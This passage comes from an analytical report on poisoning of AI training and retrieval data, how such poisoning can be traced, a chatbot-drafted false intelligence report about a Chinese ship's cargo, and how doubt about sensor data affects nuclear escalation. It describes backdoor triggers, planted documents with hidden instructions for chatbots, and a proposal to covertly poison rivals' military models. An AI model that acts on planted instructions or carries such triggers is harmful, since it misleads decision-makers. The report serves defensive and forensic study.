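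Speed is therefore less of an obstacle than it was in 2022, but accuracy is still a problem. Reddy and colleagues studied models that had learned to write insecure computer code and unexpectedly began giving harmful answers on other subjects. They tested whether influence scores could separate the 6,000 insecure examples from 6,000 similar secure ones. The AUC, the chance that an insecure example scores higher than a secure one, was 0.865 for one model and 0.604 for another.

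Half of the examples in that test were ones the method was meant to find. An investigator might instead have to find a few hundred poisoned examples among 939,343. If the method did as well as the better of the two results, about 127,000 clean examples would, on average, score higher than a given poisoned one. Deliberate poison might stand out more than insecure code does, but Reddy and colleagues did not test any.

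Such scores are more useful for repair than for tracing who planted the data. Reddy and colleagues removed the highest-scoring 20 percent of a public fine-tuning set, and models trained on the rest were up to 22 percent less vulnerable to an automated attack on their safety rules. Many of the 188,000 removed examples were probably harmless, which is acceptable when cleaning a dataset but means that a high score alone cannot justify accusing the person who wrote an example.

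Hershkovitz calls forensic attribution "immature and costly" and lists it as a research gap. His judgement covers poisoning in general. It fits the evidence on language models well but seems too harsh for an image classifier whose owner has kept all the training data.

### Documents planted where a system will look

Retrieval contamination needs no training, so a planted document can affect the answer to the next relevant question. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) tested AI agents from three companies with a planted scientific dataset. The agents retrieved the dataset in 84 percent of runs and repeated its false conclusions without caveat in 50 percent. When the attack failed, it was increasingly because the agents had never downloaded the data rather than because they had examined and rejected it.

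If the system has logged what it retrieved, the investigator may have only five documents to check instead of millions. The investigator can delete one, ask the question again and see whether the false claim disappears. If the attacker planted several documents that agree, deleting one may change nothing, so the investigator has to remove documents in groups, as Shan and colleagues do with training data.

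Automatic tracing is less reliable than its results on a short list of documents suggest. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) reports a detection rate of 88 percent and a false-alarm rate of 13 percent when the system retrieved five documents. With ten documents, five of them planted, the detection rate rose to 99 percent and the false-alarm rate to 58 percent. A person who knows the subject may do better by reading the ten documents.

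Reading the documents can show that a claim is false, but it may not show whether the claim's author lied, made a mistake or copied someone else's mistake.

### The Pravda network

The pro-Russian Pravda network may be an example of large-scale retrieval contamination. Hershkovitz describes how it places manipulated content in open sources, including several language editions of Wikipedia, from which AI developers may later collect training data and chatbots may retrieve answers. A false claim could therefore reach a user through both training and retrieval.

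Hershkovitz links the network to Russia, but even a firm link would not show who wrote a particular article or whether anyone meant it for chatbots.

When a chatbot repeats one of the network's claims, the operators may have planned it, or the chatbot may have found little else on the subject (a *data void*). A tester can check for a data void by adding a few accurate articles to the material the chatbot searches and asking the question again. If the false claim disappears from the answer, the chatbot lacked better sources the first time.

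But a data void does not rule out a deliberate attempt to influence chatbots, since anyone who wanted them to repeat a claim would do well to choose a subject that nobody else had covered. The chatbots' answers would look the same if the operators had been targeting search engines or trying to publish as much as possible. An investigator would need the operators' instructions, messages or contracts to learn what they intended.

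### From a document to its author

The place where a document appeared may reveal little about who wrote it. The discussion pages that Graf and colleagues studied, for example, belong to third parties. If someone plants a false report in the comments below a local newspaper's article, a trace leads to the newspaper, which may have the commenter's email and IP addresses or may have deleted them years ago.

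Poisoning also leaves little of the evidence that investigators of computer intrusions rely on. As Hershkovitz points out, an attacker may be able to plant corrupted material where developers are likely to collect it, without breaking into anything. The possible culprits include states, criminals, commercial rivals, insiders and people with very few resources. If 250 documents are enough for some effects, investigators can infer little about an attacker's means from the scale of the attack.

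The wording of the documents, their upload times and the accounts that uploaded them may still help identify who planted them. The choice of target is a weaker clue because the attacker may have chosen it to frame whoever appears to benefit, as may have happened with the false warship tracks.

### A proposal to poison rivals' data

In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues that the United States should secretly poison the training data of Chinese and Russian military AI, for example to make it misidentify American equipment. Part of the attraction for him is that such sabotage is difficult to attribute. He thinks the most effective method would be to use an insider at a foreign laboratory or contractor, whose work would be "nearly impossible to attribute". The president would have to approve each operation and Congress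 would have to be told. The article gives Conti's own views and is not US policy.

Conti acknowledges that rivals could do the same to the United States, which is particularly exposed because it uses open-source, commercial and foreign data. He also acknowledges that they might keep using a damaged system and blame Washington if it killed civilians. He suggests triggers that work only in narrowly defined military situations, and concedes that poisoning could make errors more likely but could not guarantee them.

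The experiments do not show that a saboteur would have the control these safeguards require. Hu and colleagues could measure their backdoor at every stage because they trained the models themselves. A saboteur could not test a rival's classified model, so he would not know whether later training had weakened the trigger or caused more inputs to set it off. A model that has learned to mistake American armoured vehicles for civilian trucks may also mistake civilian trucks for armoured vehicles. Poisoning a public dataset would be even worse, because allies and American companies might train on the same files. Using an insider avoids that problem, but if he is caught, his employer may learn who sent him.

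The proposal's two aims also conflict. Conti wants to degrade the rival's system, which works only while the rival does not know about the tampering, and to destroy the rival's trust in it, which requires the rival to at least suspect tampering. A government that suspects such a programme has reason to attribute more errors to sabotage, including accidental ones caused by a badly labelled set of photographs. The United States would find it hard to prove that it had not tampered with the data, because the methods Conti recommends are meant to leave no evidence either way.

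## The 2026 intelligence report that nearly led to the boarding of a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had produced the report with the help of a chatbot, and the claim about the cargo was false. Press accounts attribute the error to the chatbot and mention no adversary. They are probably right, but nobody has published the records that would rule out a planted document, a forged manifest or a poisoned model.

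### What CNN's sources described

CNN broke the story on 18 September 2026 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which describes a report that caused alarm as it circulated through the military. Nearly every later account repeats CNN's, so their agreement does not confirm the story.

The episode began with intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. A Special Operations Command analyst asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence (intercepted transmissions) and produced the false finding that the ship was carrying nuclear-weapons components. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

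According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, four people told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship, two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the intelligence more closely, found out how the analyst had produced it, and called the operation off. One source described the report as "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

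CNN could not determine what the ship was actually carrying, and AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that the network did not specify the ship's destination. CNN also could not determine whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* mentions GenAI.mil, a platform the Pentagon had recently introduced for its staff, but notes that nobody has identified it as the tool. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* lists several other suppliers with Pentagon agreements. An investigator would need to know which tool it was to learn whose computers hold the records. Whether it was commercial or governmental may make little difference to the quality of its answers, since a former senior official told CNN that the internal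 tools are mostly copies of commercial ones.

The government has neither confirmed nor denied the story. In The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, a Defense Department official said that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports and is committed to "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs". Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, then asked inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to investigate. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* quotes their letter, which refers to a "potential AI-hallucination", meaning a statement that a model may have made up. Report's *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026) adds that the senators want the watchdogs to have access to any similar cases that are not yet public.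 No inspector general appears to have published a finding.

### Why the error got so far

The second use of AI made the finding look like ordinary intelligence. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* points out that military decision-makers are used to treating reports in this format as reliable. The rewriting may also have changed the meaning, though only the drafts would show whether it did. If the chatbot had first written that some of the cargo could be used in a weapons programme, and the finished report stated that it was meant for one, the worst error would have entered at the formatting stage.

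Combining the sources may also have made the claim more convincing. In Global Times' *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, Tian Feng, a former research director at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, said that analysts need to keep up the traditional practice of checking information against several sources. Readers of the intelligence report could easily have thought that someone had done this, because the report drew on both public information and intercepts. But the intercepts might have established only the ship's route, and the claim about its cargo might have rested on the chatbot's guess.

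Some intelligence officials told CNN that the rapid adoption of AI pressures analysts to produce and share information faster, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*. Different parts of the government use different tools, with no single standard for verifying their output.

The officers who dealt with the false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980 could compare their screens with direct feeds from satellites and radars. Officials could not check this claim that way from an aircraft, because cargo in a closed container is invisible from outside, so they had to go back through the paperwork. Learning that a chatbot had written the report gave them good reason to doubt it but did not prove it false. Someone must also have compared the claim with the underlying intelligence or learned about the cargo in another way. CNN's sources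 do not appear to have explained which, or what made officials look again.

### What would confirm a model error

A model error is the most likely cause, partly because such errors are common. One source told CNN that similar hallucinations had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community, which raises the prior odds of an innocent cause. The lack of any public mention of an adversary is weaker evidence, because there is no public sign that anyone looked for one. The people involved also have reasons to blame the software, since doing so protects the officials who nearly acted on the report and helps those who object to the Pentagon's haste in adopting AI.

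Suppose the manifest listed vacuum pumps, which both uranium enrichment plants and food factories use. An investigator would start with the complete conversation, including the analyst's questions, any attached files and the standing instructions from the chatbot's operator. If the analyst had asked which items might belong to a nuclear weapons programme, his question could have led the chatbot to pick out the pumps. That would still be an error, but a better procedure might have prevented it.

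The investigator would then need every text the chatbot had read. The published accounts differ on how it got them. Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* reports that the chatbot itself combined open sources with signals intelligence held by the government, which suggests that it could search a database. The Indian Express reports that the analyst fed it both kinds of material. If he pasted everything in, the conversation contains all of it, but if the chatbot ran its own searches, the investigator would also need a log of the passages it retrieved.

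A planted document would probably be among those passages. An attacker could have published a false article about the ship, or a page with a hidden instruction telling chatbots to describe the pumps as centrifuge equipment. If none of the passages contained the nuclear claim or such an instruction, the investigator could largely rule out a planted document. If one contained the claim, its writer might still have made an honest mistake.

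A forged manifest would have misled even a chatbot that worked perfectly. The investigator could check for forgery by comparing the copy in the intelligence files with those held by the shipping company, the port of loading and the customs service. There is some reason to doubt a forgery, because the accounts say the chatbot misidentified the cargo, which implies that some better source described it correctly. Signals intelligence can mislead in the same way. Someone who knows that the Americans are listening can discuss an imaginary cargo over the radio, so an authentic intercept can still contain false information.

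To check for a poisoned model, the investigator has to know exactly which version answered the question, because developers often change a model without changing its name. Comparing its files with the developer's originals would reveal tampering after delivery but not poisoning during training, which the investigator could trace only with the developer's help and the training data.

The investigator can also run the same version again on the same inputs. One attempt is not enough, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. If an error appears in a share *p* of runs, the chance of not seeing it in *n* runs is

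$$(1-p)^n$$

An error that occurs in 2 percent of runs has a 13 percent chance of not appearing in 100 attempts, and about a 5 percent chance of not appearing in 150. Running another developer's model on the same inputs helps to separate a problem in the texts from a problem in the model. The possible causes would tend to give these results:

| Cause | Same model | Another developer's model | Further check |
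|---|---|---|---|
| Chance invention | Error is rare | Error is rare | Confirm that no text contains the claim |
| Regular misreading | Error is common | Error may be rare or common | Reword the entry about the pumps |
| Planted document | Error is common | Error is common | Remove the document and trace its origin |
| Forged manifest | Error is common | Error is common | Compare copies from the port and the shipper |
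| Poisoned model | Error is common | Error is rare | Change details that should not matter |

These are tendencies, and some causes will be hard to separate. Two developers may have trained their models on much the same web pages, so both models could misread the entry in the same way. A hidden instruction written for one chatbot may fail on another, which would make a planted document look like a problem in the model.

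Telling a regular misreading from the effect of poisoned training data is even harder. The investigator could change only the ship's name. If the nuclear claim then disappeared, the name might be a trigger that an attacker had put into the training data. But the name might also have had this effect because the training data included genuine news reports that linked the ship to smuggling.

With complete records, an investigator could probably do most of this work in a day or two, apart from getting documents from foreign ports. If the texts contained no nuclear claim, the copies of the manifest matched, and the error came and went at random, a model error would be by far the best explanation. If the analyst had used a commercial chatbot and deleted the conversation, much of the evidence might be gone. Rerunning a reconstructed question could still show that the chatbot could make the mistake,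 but not that the mistake had the same cause in the spring.

### What a provenance record can prove

An investigator can rely on such records only if nobody could have changed them without being detected. In May 2025 guidance on AI data security, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency and partner agencies recommended three techniques that together make up a provenance record: cryptographic hashes, digital signatures and append-only logs.

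A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string that serves as its fingerprint. The widely used SHA-256 produces 64 characters. If someone changes "12 vacuum pumps" to "72 vacuum pumps" in the manifest, the new fingerprint is completely different. Finding a second file with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. An investigator with a fingerprint taken the day the manifest reached Hawaii can therefore check whether the chatbot read the same file.

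A hash alone does not show who made the file, because anyone can calculate one. To sign a file, the sender combines its hash with a secret number called a private key. Recipients check the result with a matching public key, which cannot be used to create signatures. If the check succeeds, someone with the private key signed exactly this file. The signer is usually the sender but could be someone using a stolen key. Stuxnet's makers, for example, used two stolen digital certificates.

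An append-only log records events in order and accepts additions but no changes. One way to build it is to include the previous entry's hash in each new one. If $d_i$ is the *i*-th event and *H* the hash function, the entry's hash is

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\Vert\, d_i)$$

where the two bars mean that the computer joins the two pieces of data before it calculates the hash. For the Chinese ship, the events might be the arrival of the manifest, the analyst's question, each retrieved passage, the model's version and answer, the rewritten report and its distribution. Anyone who later altered the question would change its hash and every hash after it. An intruder who controlled the whole log could recalculate them all, so a separate organisation has to keep a copy of the latest hash.

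None of this shows that the data are true. A provenance record can rule out tampering along the way, but not a lie at the source or a model's misreading. If a smuggler lists machine parts as kitchen equipment and signs the manifest, the signature is valid. If the analyst had signed his report about nuclear components, his signature would also have been valid, because the report came from him and nobody altered it on the way. A web page saved with its hash proves what the chatbot read, even if everything on the page is wrong.

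Showing the log to the report's readers might have helped most in this case. The first officer to open the report could have seen that a chatbot had identified the cargo and that no person had checked its answer against the manifest. Instead, people discovered this when aircraft were already in the air.

### The school strike in Minab

A US missile strike on an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab in February 2026, when the war began, appears to have had a different cause. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports more than 150 deaths, while Report puts the toll at nearly 200 children and adults.

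According to Air Force Times, people briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command had calculated the target's coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency data that nobody had updated to show the school. If that is right, the cause was a fault in the procedure for keeping records current, and neither enemy tampering nor model error is needed to explain what happened.

Accounts differ about whether anyone noticed the problem beforehand. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays the Los Angeles Times, the military missed a note identifying the target as a school. According to Report, which relays CNN, commanders disregarded a warning that the intelligence was badly out of date. In the first account, reviewers failed to detect the error, while in the second, somebody detected it but commanders did not act on the warning.

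The Decoder describes a further check that may have been available, an optional process called target vetting that tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. Central Command reviewed its targets before the campaign, but it is unclear whether anyone used this process. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip it for strikes on the first day of a campaign. Reviewers had many targets to check, since US forces hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. If one record in 500 was out of date and no check caught the errors, a list of 1,000 targets would contain two of them.

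The extent of AI's role in the strike is still disputed. Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* cites multiple sources who said that tools including Anthropic's Claude had sifted data and flagged potential targets in the war. Two sources told CBS News that Claude was used in the attack on Iran, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*, but the Pentagon had not said exactly how it used the model. Central Command head Admiral Brad Cooper said that AI tools helped pick targets and that humans approved the strike, according to a summary in Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*. These reports do not establish that an AI system proposed the school as a target.

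Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign, blame humans. The three senators refer to reports of an AI targeting platform that relied on outdated geographical data. Both accounts could be accurate, because a platform can pass on an old record without making a mistake, and the people who failed to update or check that record would still be responsible. But if the platform also had a recent picture of the school and did not use it, a model error would have contributed.

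To find out, an investigator would need to know who or what first proposed the target, which records and pictures were available, and who saw the note or warning. If an AI system proposed it, the investigator could correct the database entry and rerun the same version of the system. If the school then dropped off the list, the old entry was probably the cause.

A digital signature would not have exposed the error, because the entry could have been a genuine, unaltered record from the Defense Intelligence Agency and still have described a building that had since become a school. Showing when someone last observed the building would be more useful. The date of the last edit can mislead, because a clerk may have corrected the spelling of a street name without looking at a new picture. A recent satellite image would also have provided a kind of independent check that was not available for the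 ship's closed containers.

No published evidence suggests that an intruder deleted an update, but the entry alone is not enough to rule that out. An append-only log would show whether anyone had ever recorded the school.

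## How doubt about data affects escalation

If someone had doubted the report about the Chinese ship's cargo sooner, US forces would not have come so close to boarding the ship. But doubt can also be dangerous. A government that distrusts its sensors may ignore a real attack, or treat a satellite failure as the start of one. Its response depends on how likely an attack seems, how much harm each mistake would do, and whether it thinks it can safely wait.

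### Four routes to a wider conflict

A government can act on a false warning. Saltini (2024), in *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems*, points out that an intruder could make leaders see a threat that does not exist without touching a nuclear system, by compromising AI surveillance that supplies information to nuclear command. Johnson and Krabill (2020), in *AI, Cyberspace, and Nuclear Weapons*, imagine a smaller case, in which one state spoofs another's target-recognition system so that it labels an airliner as a military target. A person looking at the image would probably recognise the airliner, but the supervisors do not notice the error in time.

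A government can also dismiss a true warning as false. Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he would have been wrong if the United States had launched exactly five. The resulting losses can then push a government towards harsher measures. Saltini warns that a state whose networked forces had failed one after another might consider limited nuclear use as a last resort.

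Rejecting correct data can also lead directly to an attack. In 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgement instead.

A government may be right that someone has acted against it but blame the wrong state. In another of Johnson and Krabill's invented cases, State A hires hackers to make a fake video of State B's commanders planning a strike on State C. The hackers leak it into the AI systems that State C uses to analyse intelligence. State C escalates, and State B, which has done nothing, strikes back. State A intended this result, so the escalation is inadvertent only for the two states it deceived.

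Finally, a government can mistake a fault in its own sensors for the start of an attack. A sensor that stops reporting may be enough to cause this mistake, even without a false reading. The officers who depend on a radar see the same blank screen whether its power supply failed or someone is blinding it before a strike.

### The probability at which acting makes sense

Decision theory offers a simple rule for choosing between acting on a warning and waiting. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, *F* the cost of acting wrongly, when there is no attack, and *M* the cost of failing to act when there is one. Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. Waiting is a mistake with probability *p*, so its expected cost is *pM*. Acting is the better choice when

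$$(1-p)F < pM, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that *F* is 9 and *M* is 1, as they might be for a nuclear-armed state with missile submarines at sea. If the state waits and the attack is real, it suffers more damage than it had to but can still retaliate, whereas if it launches on a false warning, it starts a nuclear war. The threshold is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9.

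A warning from a feed that the officers fully trust gives a probability of attack of 0.95, so the state acts. Now suppose that the officers see a 10 percent chance that the feed is false, and that in this case the probability of attack is only 0.05. The overall probability is

$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.86$$

which is below the threshold, so the state waits. If the warning was false, doubt has prevented a catastrophe. If it was true, doubt has led the state to dismiss a real attack.

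In this example, even a 6 percent chance that the feed is false is enough to make the state wait. An opponent planning a real attack might therefore be able to make the state wait just by letting it discover traces of an old intrusion in its warning computers, without falsifying any data.

The threshold also depends on the action. Starting a bomber's engines does little harm if the warning is false and may save the aircraft if it is true. With *F* at 1 and *M* at 19, the threshold is 0.05, and a warning too doubtful to justify a launch easily justifies starting the engines. This is roughly how US commanders behaved in June 1980. But a precaution becomes more dangerous if the other side can see it and thinks it is preparation for an attack. Johnson and Krabill warn that a false alarm could lead armed forces to put nuclear weapons on high alert even if somebody later discovered the deception.

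Retaliation has a stricter requirement, because *p* must be the probability that a particular state attacked. If officers are 95 percent sure that an attack happened and, given an attack, 70 percent sure that State B was behind it, the probability that State B attacked is 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.67. That is far too low to justify retaliation if the threshold is 0.9. Striking an innocent state also creates a second enemy, which raises *F* and therefore the threshold.

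### How the same doubt can hasten action

In the example, the officers assumed that an attack was unlikely if the feed was false. This makes sense if a computer has broken down, but an intruder may have entered the system to prepare an attack. Suppose the officers think a false feed would mean a 50 percent chance of attack instead of 5 percent. The overall probability is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.905, and the state acts. The probability rose only because the officers changed their minds about why the feed might be false, without learning anything new about missiles, so a wrong diagnosis could be enough to start a war.

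Doubt can also make leaders more afraid to wait. If they suspect that someone has broken into their warning system, they may fear that the intruder can also cut off their orders, and that they might lose the ability to respond at all if they wait. If this fear doubles *M* from 1 to 2, the threshold falls to 9/11, or about 0.82, so a probability of 0.86 is enough to act on.

| Situation | Probability of attack | Threshold | Decision |
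|---|---|---|---|
| Officers trust the feed | 0.95 | 0.90 | Act |
| 10% chance of a false feed, probably a fault | 0.86 | 0.90 | Wait |
| 10% chance of a false feed, possibly preparation for an attack | 0.905 | 0.90 | Act |
| 10% chance of a false feed, probably a fault, but waiting costs twice as much | 0.86 | 0.82 | Act |

A 2026 study of command and control by the research organisation RAND Europe supports the concern about waiting. It concludes that a state may have an incentive to strike first or escalate if it is unsure whether its command and means to retaliate would survive an attack. It also concludes that a command system spread over many places can strengthen deterrence. Such a system keeps *M* low in the rule.

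A screen that shows no attack can also lead to escalation if officers doubt it. Suppose they would put the chance of an attack at 0.1 percent if they trusted the quiet feed. If they instead think there is a 10 percent chance that someone is replaying old readings, as happened at Natanz, and a 20 percent chance of an attack if so, their overall estimate rises to about 2 percent. That is far too low to justify a launch, but it may be enough for the government to disperse its bombers.

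Leaders who fear being cut off can also authorise lower commanders in advance to launch nuclear weapons (*predelegation*), or let a machine launch them. This reduces the pressure to strike early, because retaliation no longer depends on a single link to the capital. But predelegation also means that more people could launch by mistake, often with less information than the central command would have. If each of 20 commanders independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of launching by mistake during a crisis, the chance that at least one does is about 2 percent.

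Software can make all these judgements harder. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025) warns that an opaque recommendation from an AI decision-support system can bias a leader towards acting, and that military AI may leave less time to decide. A leader who sees only a recommendation to disperse the bombers cannot tell how much it depends on the feed the officers distrust.

### Wargames about weaknesses in nuclear command

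The rule describes what a government should do given its beliefs, not what people do. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on a wargame about nuclear command, control and communications, the network through which leaders receive warnings and send orders. The 580 players formed 115 teams and played online and in places including the US Naval War College, Stanford University, Norway, Thailand and Argentina. Most were experienced professionals, but only 16 percent said they had nuclear expertise.

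Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and claimed the territory. In the second, it invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first. The teams wrote a plan for each scenario, choosing from 16 possible actions, and the players then answered questions about their reasons.

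The researchers randomly assigned the teams to four groups. Teams in the first group had a cyber weapon that could stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons. Teams in the second learned from intelligence that the neighbour had such a weapon against them. In the third group both sides had one, and in the control group neither did. The handouts described both weapons in almost the same words, stating that they were very likely to work but for an unknown length of time.

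No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and 9 percent did in the second. The rate was 21 percent among teams that had the cyber weapon and were not vulnerable, 11 percent among teams that had the weapon and were vulnerable, and zero both among teams that were only vulnerable and in the control group. If vulnerability drove countries to strike first, the teams that were only vulnerable should have had the highest rate.

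Nuclear alerts followed a similar pattern. In the first scenario, 41 percent of the teams with only the weapon put their nuclear forces on alert, as did 38 percent of the teams that had the weapon and were also vulnerable to it. Among the teams that were only vulnerable, 28 percent did so, the same share as in the control group. In the second scenario, almost 90 percent of the teams with the weapon went on alert, and the teams that were only vulnerable were the least likely to do so.

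Many players in the vulnerable teams said that the weakness had made them more cautious about nuclear weapons. One explained that the team "thought NC3 [the command network] might be compromised". This is some evidence that doubt can restrain a government, but the players doubted whether their own weapons would launch, not whether a warning was true. If a weapon may not work, there is less to gain from ordering its use. The game did not test how a government would act if it trusted its missiles but not its radar.

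More worryingly, vulnerability led some teams to plan to let lower commanders launch a nuclear strike, or to automate retaliation, so that the neighbour could not disarm them by cutting off their leaders. One team with both the weapon and the vulnerability told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command network. Commanders who mistook a computer failure for such an attack could have started a nuclear war by following their orders.

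The side that could tamper was more aggressive than the side that feared tampering. In the second scenario, 82 percent of teams with only the cyber weapon used it, as did 92 percent of those with both the weapon and the vulnerability. Many combined it with air strikes or other attacks on the neighbour's nuclear forces. Schneider and colleagues blame overconfidence, though the players had some reason for confidence because their handout said the weapon would probably work. Better evidence of overconfidence is that just over 30 percent of teams without a cyber weapon wrote one into their plans for the second scenario anyway.

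Attacking nuclear command networks could confuse the leaders whose judgement everyone would then depend on. Lindsay's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* lists confusion in decision-making and organisational breakdown among the underappreciated risks of such attacks.

If the 115 teams were split evenly, each group had only about 29, and 21 percent is about six teams. With no nuclear use among 29 vulnerable teams, the true rate for such teams could still be as high as about 10 percent. The result is evidence against a strong general tendency to strike first out of fear, but it does not rule out that fear would lead one government in 20 to do so.

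In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider (2026) argues that the effect of a cyber threat also depends on how the network is built. If most information or orders pass through a few central computers, a successful attack on one could have a large effect, which can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation. Complex networks and connections between nuclear and conventional systems make inadvertent escalation more likely. The podcast Horns of a Dilemma (2026) describes how she applies percolation theory, the mathematics of how a network stays connected or breaks up as its links fail. For example, an intruder in one computer can cast doubt on ten radars if they all report only through it, but not if each radar also reports directly to several command posts, as some did at the time of the false alarms in 1979 and 1980.

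### Sensors that serve both conventional and nuclear forces

A government can be right that someone has attacked its sensors and still misjudge the reason. *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) examines satellites, radars and communication systems that support both nuclear and conventional forces. US early-warning satellites, for example, watch for a nuclear attack but also alert defences against non-nuclear missiles, according to an article in War on the Rocks. An enemy in a conventional war therefore has a reason to attack the satellites to weaken those defences.

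The National Interest's *How Russia, China or America Could Accidentally Start a Nuclear War* quotes one of Acton's examples, in which Russia finds that missile defences in Europe are stopping its non-nuclear missiles, so it attacks the American satellites or radars that support those defences. Washington sees that it is losing its warning system and concludes that Russia is preparing a limited nuclear strike on the United States. Acton calls this "misinterpreted warning".

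Acton also describes a "damage-limitation window". The United States openly plans for operations to limit the damage it would suffer in a nuclear war, and it would need its warning and command systems to carry them out. If it seemed about to lose these systems during a conventional war, its leaders might fear that they could no longer limit the damage by the time the war turned nuclear, and escalate while the systems still worked. In a preface added later, Acton stressed that such operations would almost certainly fail against Russia or China. The danger arises because leaders may not fully understand this.

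A government that finds an intruder in its warning network may think he is preparing to disable it, even if he only wants to spy. Johnson and Krabill write that Chinese analysts regard intrusion into their country's nuclear command network as highly escalatory even if the aim is espionage, while Russian analysts tend to consider their own network better isolated. The same intrusion could therefore be more dangerous in one country than in the other.

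Acton's reasoning about attacks also shows why an ordinary fault could be dangerous in wartime. Suppose a satellite fails by itself about once in ten years, so the chance of a failure on any given day is about 1 in 3,650. If it goes silent on a day when officers put the chance of an attack on it at 1 in 100, they will think an attack about 36 times as likely as a fault. But if the true chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000, the probability of a fault is about 73 percent. Officers have no good way to measure the chance of an attack on the first day of a war.

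A second type of sensor reduces the danger but may not remove it. Russian authors quoted in Russia Matters' *Entanglement* say that the loss of Russia's warning satellites might lead Moscow to start preparing to launch its intercontinental missiles. The launch would probably wait until ground radars confirmed an attack or were destroyed. Waiting for the radars would prevent a launch over a broken satellite as long as the radars kept working. But if their destruction counts as confirmation, an enemy who attacked both systems as part of a conventional war could trigger the launch it wanted to avoid.

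In the same publication, Chinese authors Tong Zhao and Li Bin call the risk of inadvertent escalation real and growing, but they think China's policy choices make it somewhat less serious than many foreign experts believe. Their assessment may be less reassuring if China completes the system it is developing to launch a counterstrike before incoming missiles land.

Acton makes a strong case that leaders could misread an attack on dual-use sensors, because each step of his argument follows from what the equipment does and what each side would want in a war. But the argument is not evidence of how often leaders would make this mistake. Leaders who knew his argument might first consider that the attack had a conventional purpose, and he recommends reforms so that military planners take this risk into account.

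### How people respond to doubtful AI advice

The experiment by Kahn and colleagues shows how people respond when they learn that their adviser may be unreliable. In May 2025, 236 US Army cadets at West Point had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. An AI system or a human analyst then gave advice, which the researchers had randomly made right or wrong, and the cadets could change their answers. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task in a 2022 survey.

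The instructions described the adviser either as extensively tested or as still undergoing testing. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often after advice from the adviser described as extensively tested, while the public made almost no distinction between the two. This suggests that people with the right background may adjust their trust when they learn how reliable a source is, as the decision rule requires.

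The cadets were also less likely to follow bad advice. In the easier tasks, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, they switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. These percentages appear to include trials in which the advice was right. The researchers estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent.

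Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent, and conclude that both groups were more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad. But the published total of 516 trials for cadets probably includes trials in which the cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Each cadet had five easy tasks, and AI advice came with about four in nine of them, which makes about 524 trials in all, close to the published total. If the researchers counted trials with nothing to change as rejections, the figure greatly exaggerates how often people distrusted good advice. They acknowledge that people may have kept an answer simply because they were confident in it.

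The comparison with the public has weaknesses too. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and the public had taken it three years earlier, before chatbots became common. The cadets knew more about AI and did better in practice rounds, but the difference between the groups remained after the researchers accounted for these factors. Training may explain the difference, but the experiment did not vary training.

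The participants also had no reason to suspect sabotage. "Still undergoing testing" suggests accidental errors, which can happen at any time, whereas an enemy would time errors to do the most damage. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a cadet who sensibly discounts an untested system would treat a hacked one. The cadet might discount it too little, or refuse to believe anything it reports.

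### RAND's five scenarios

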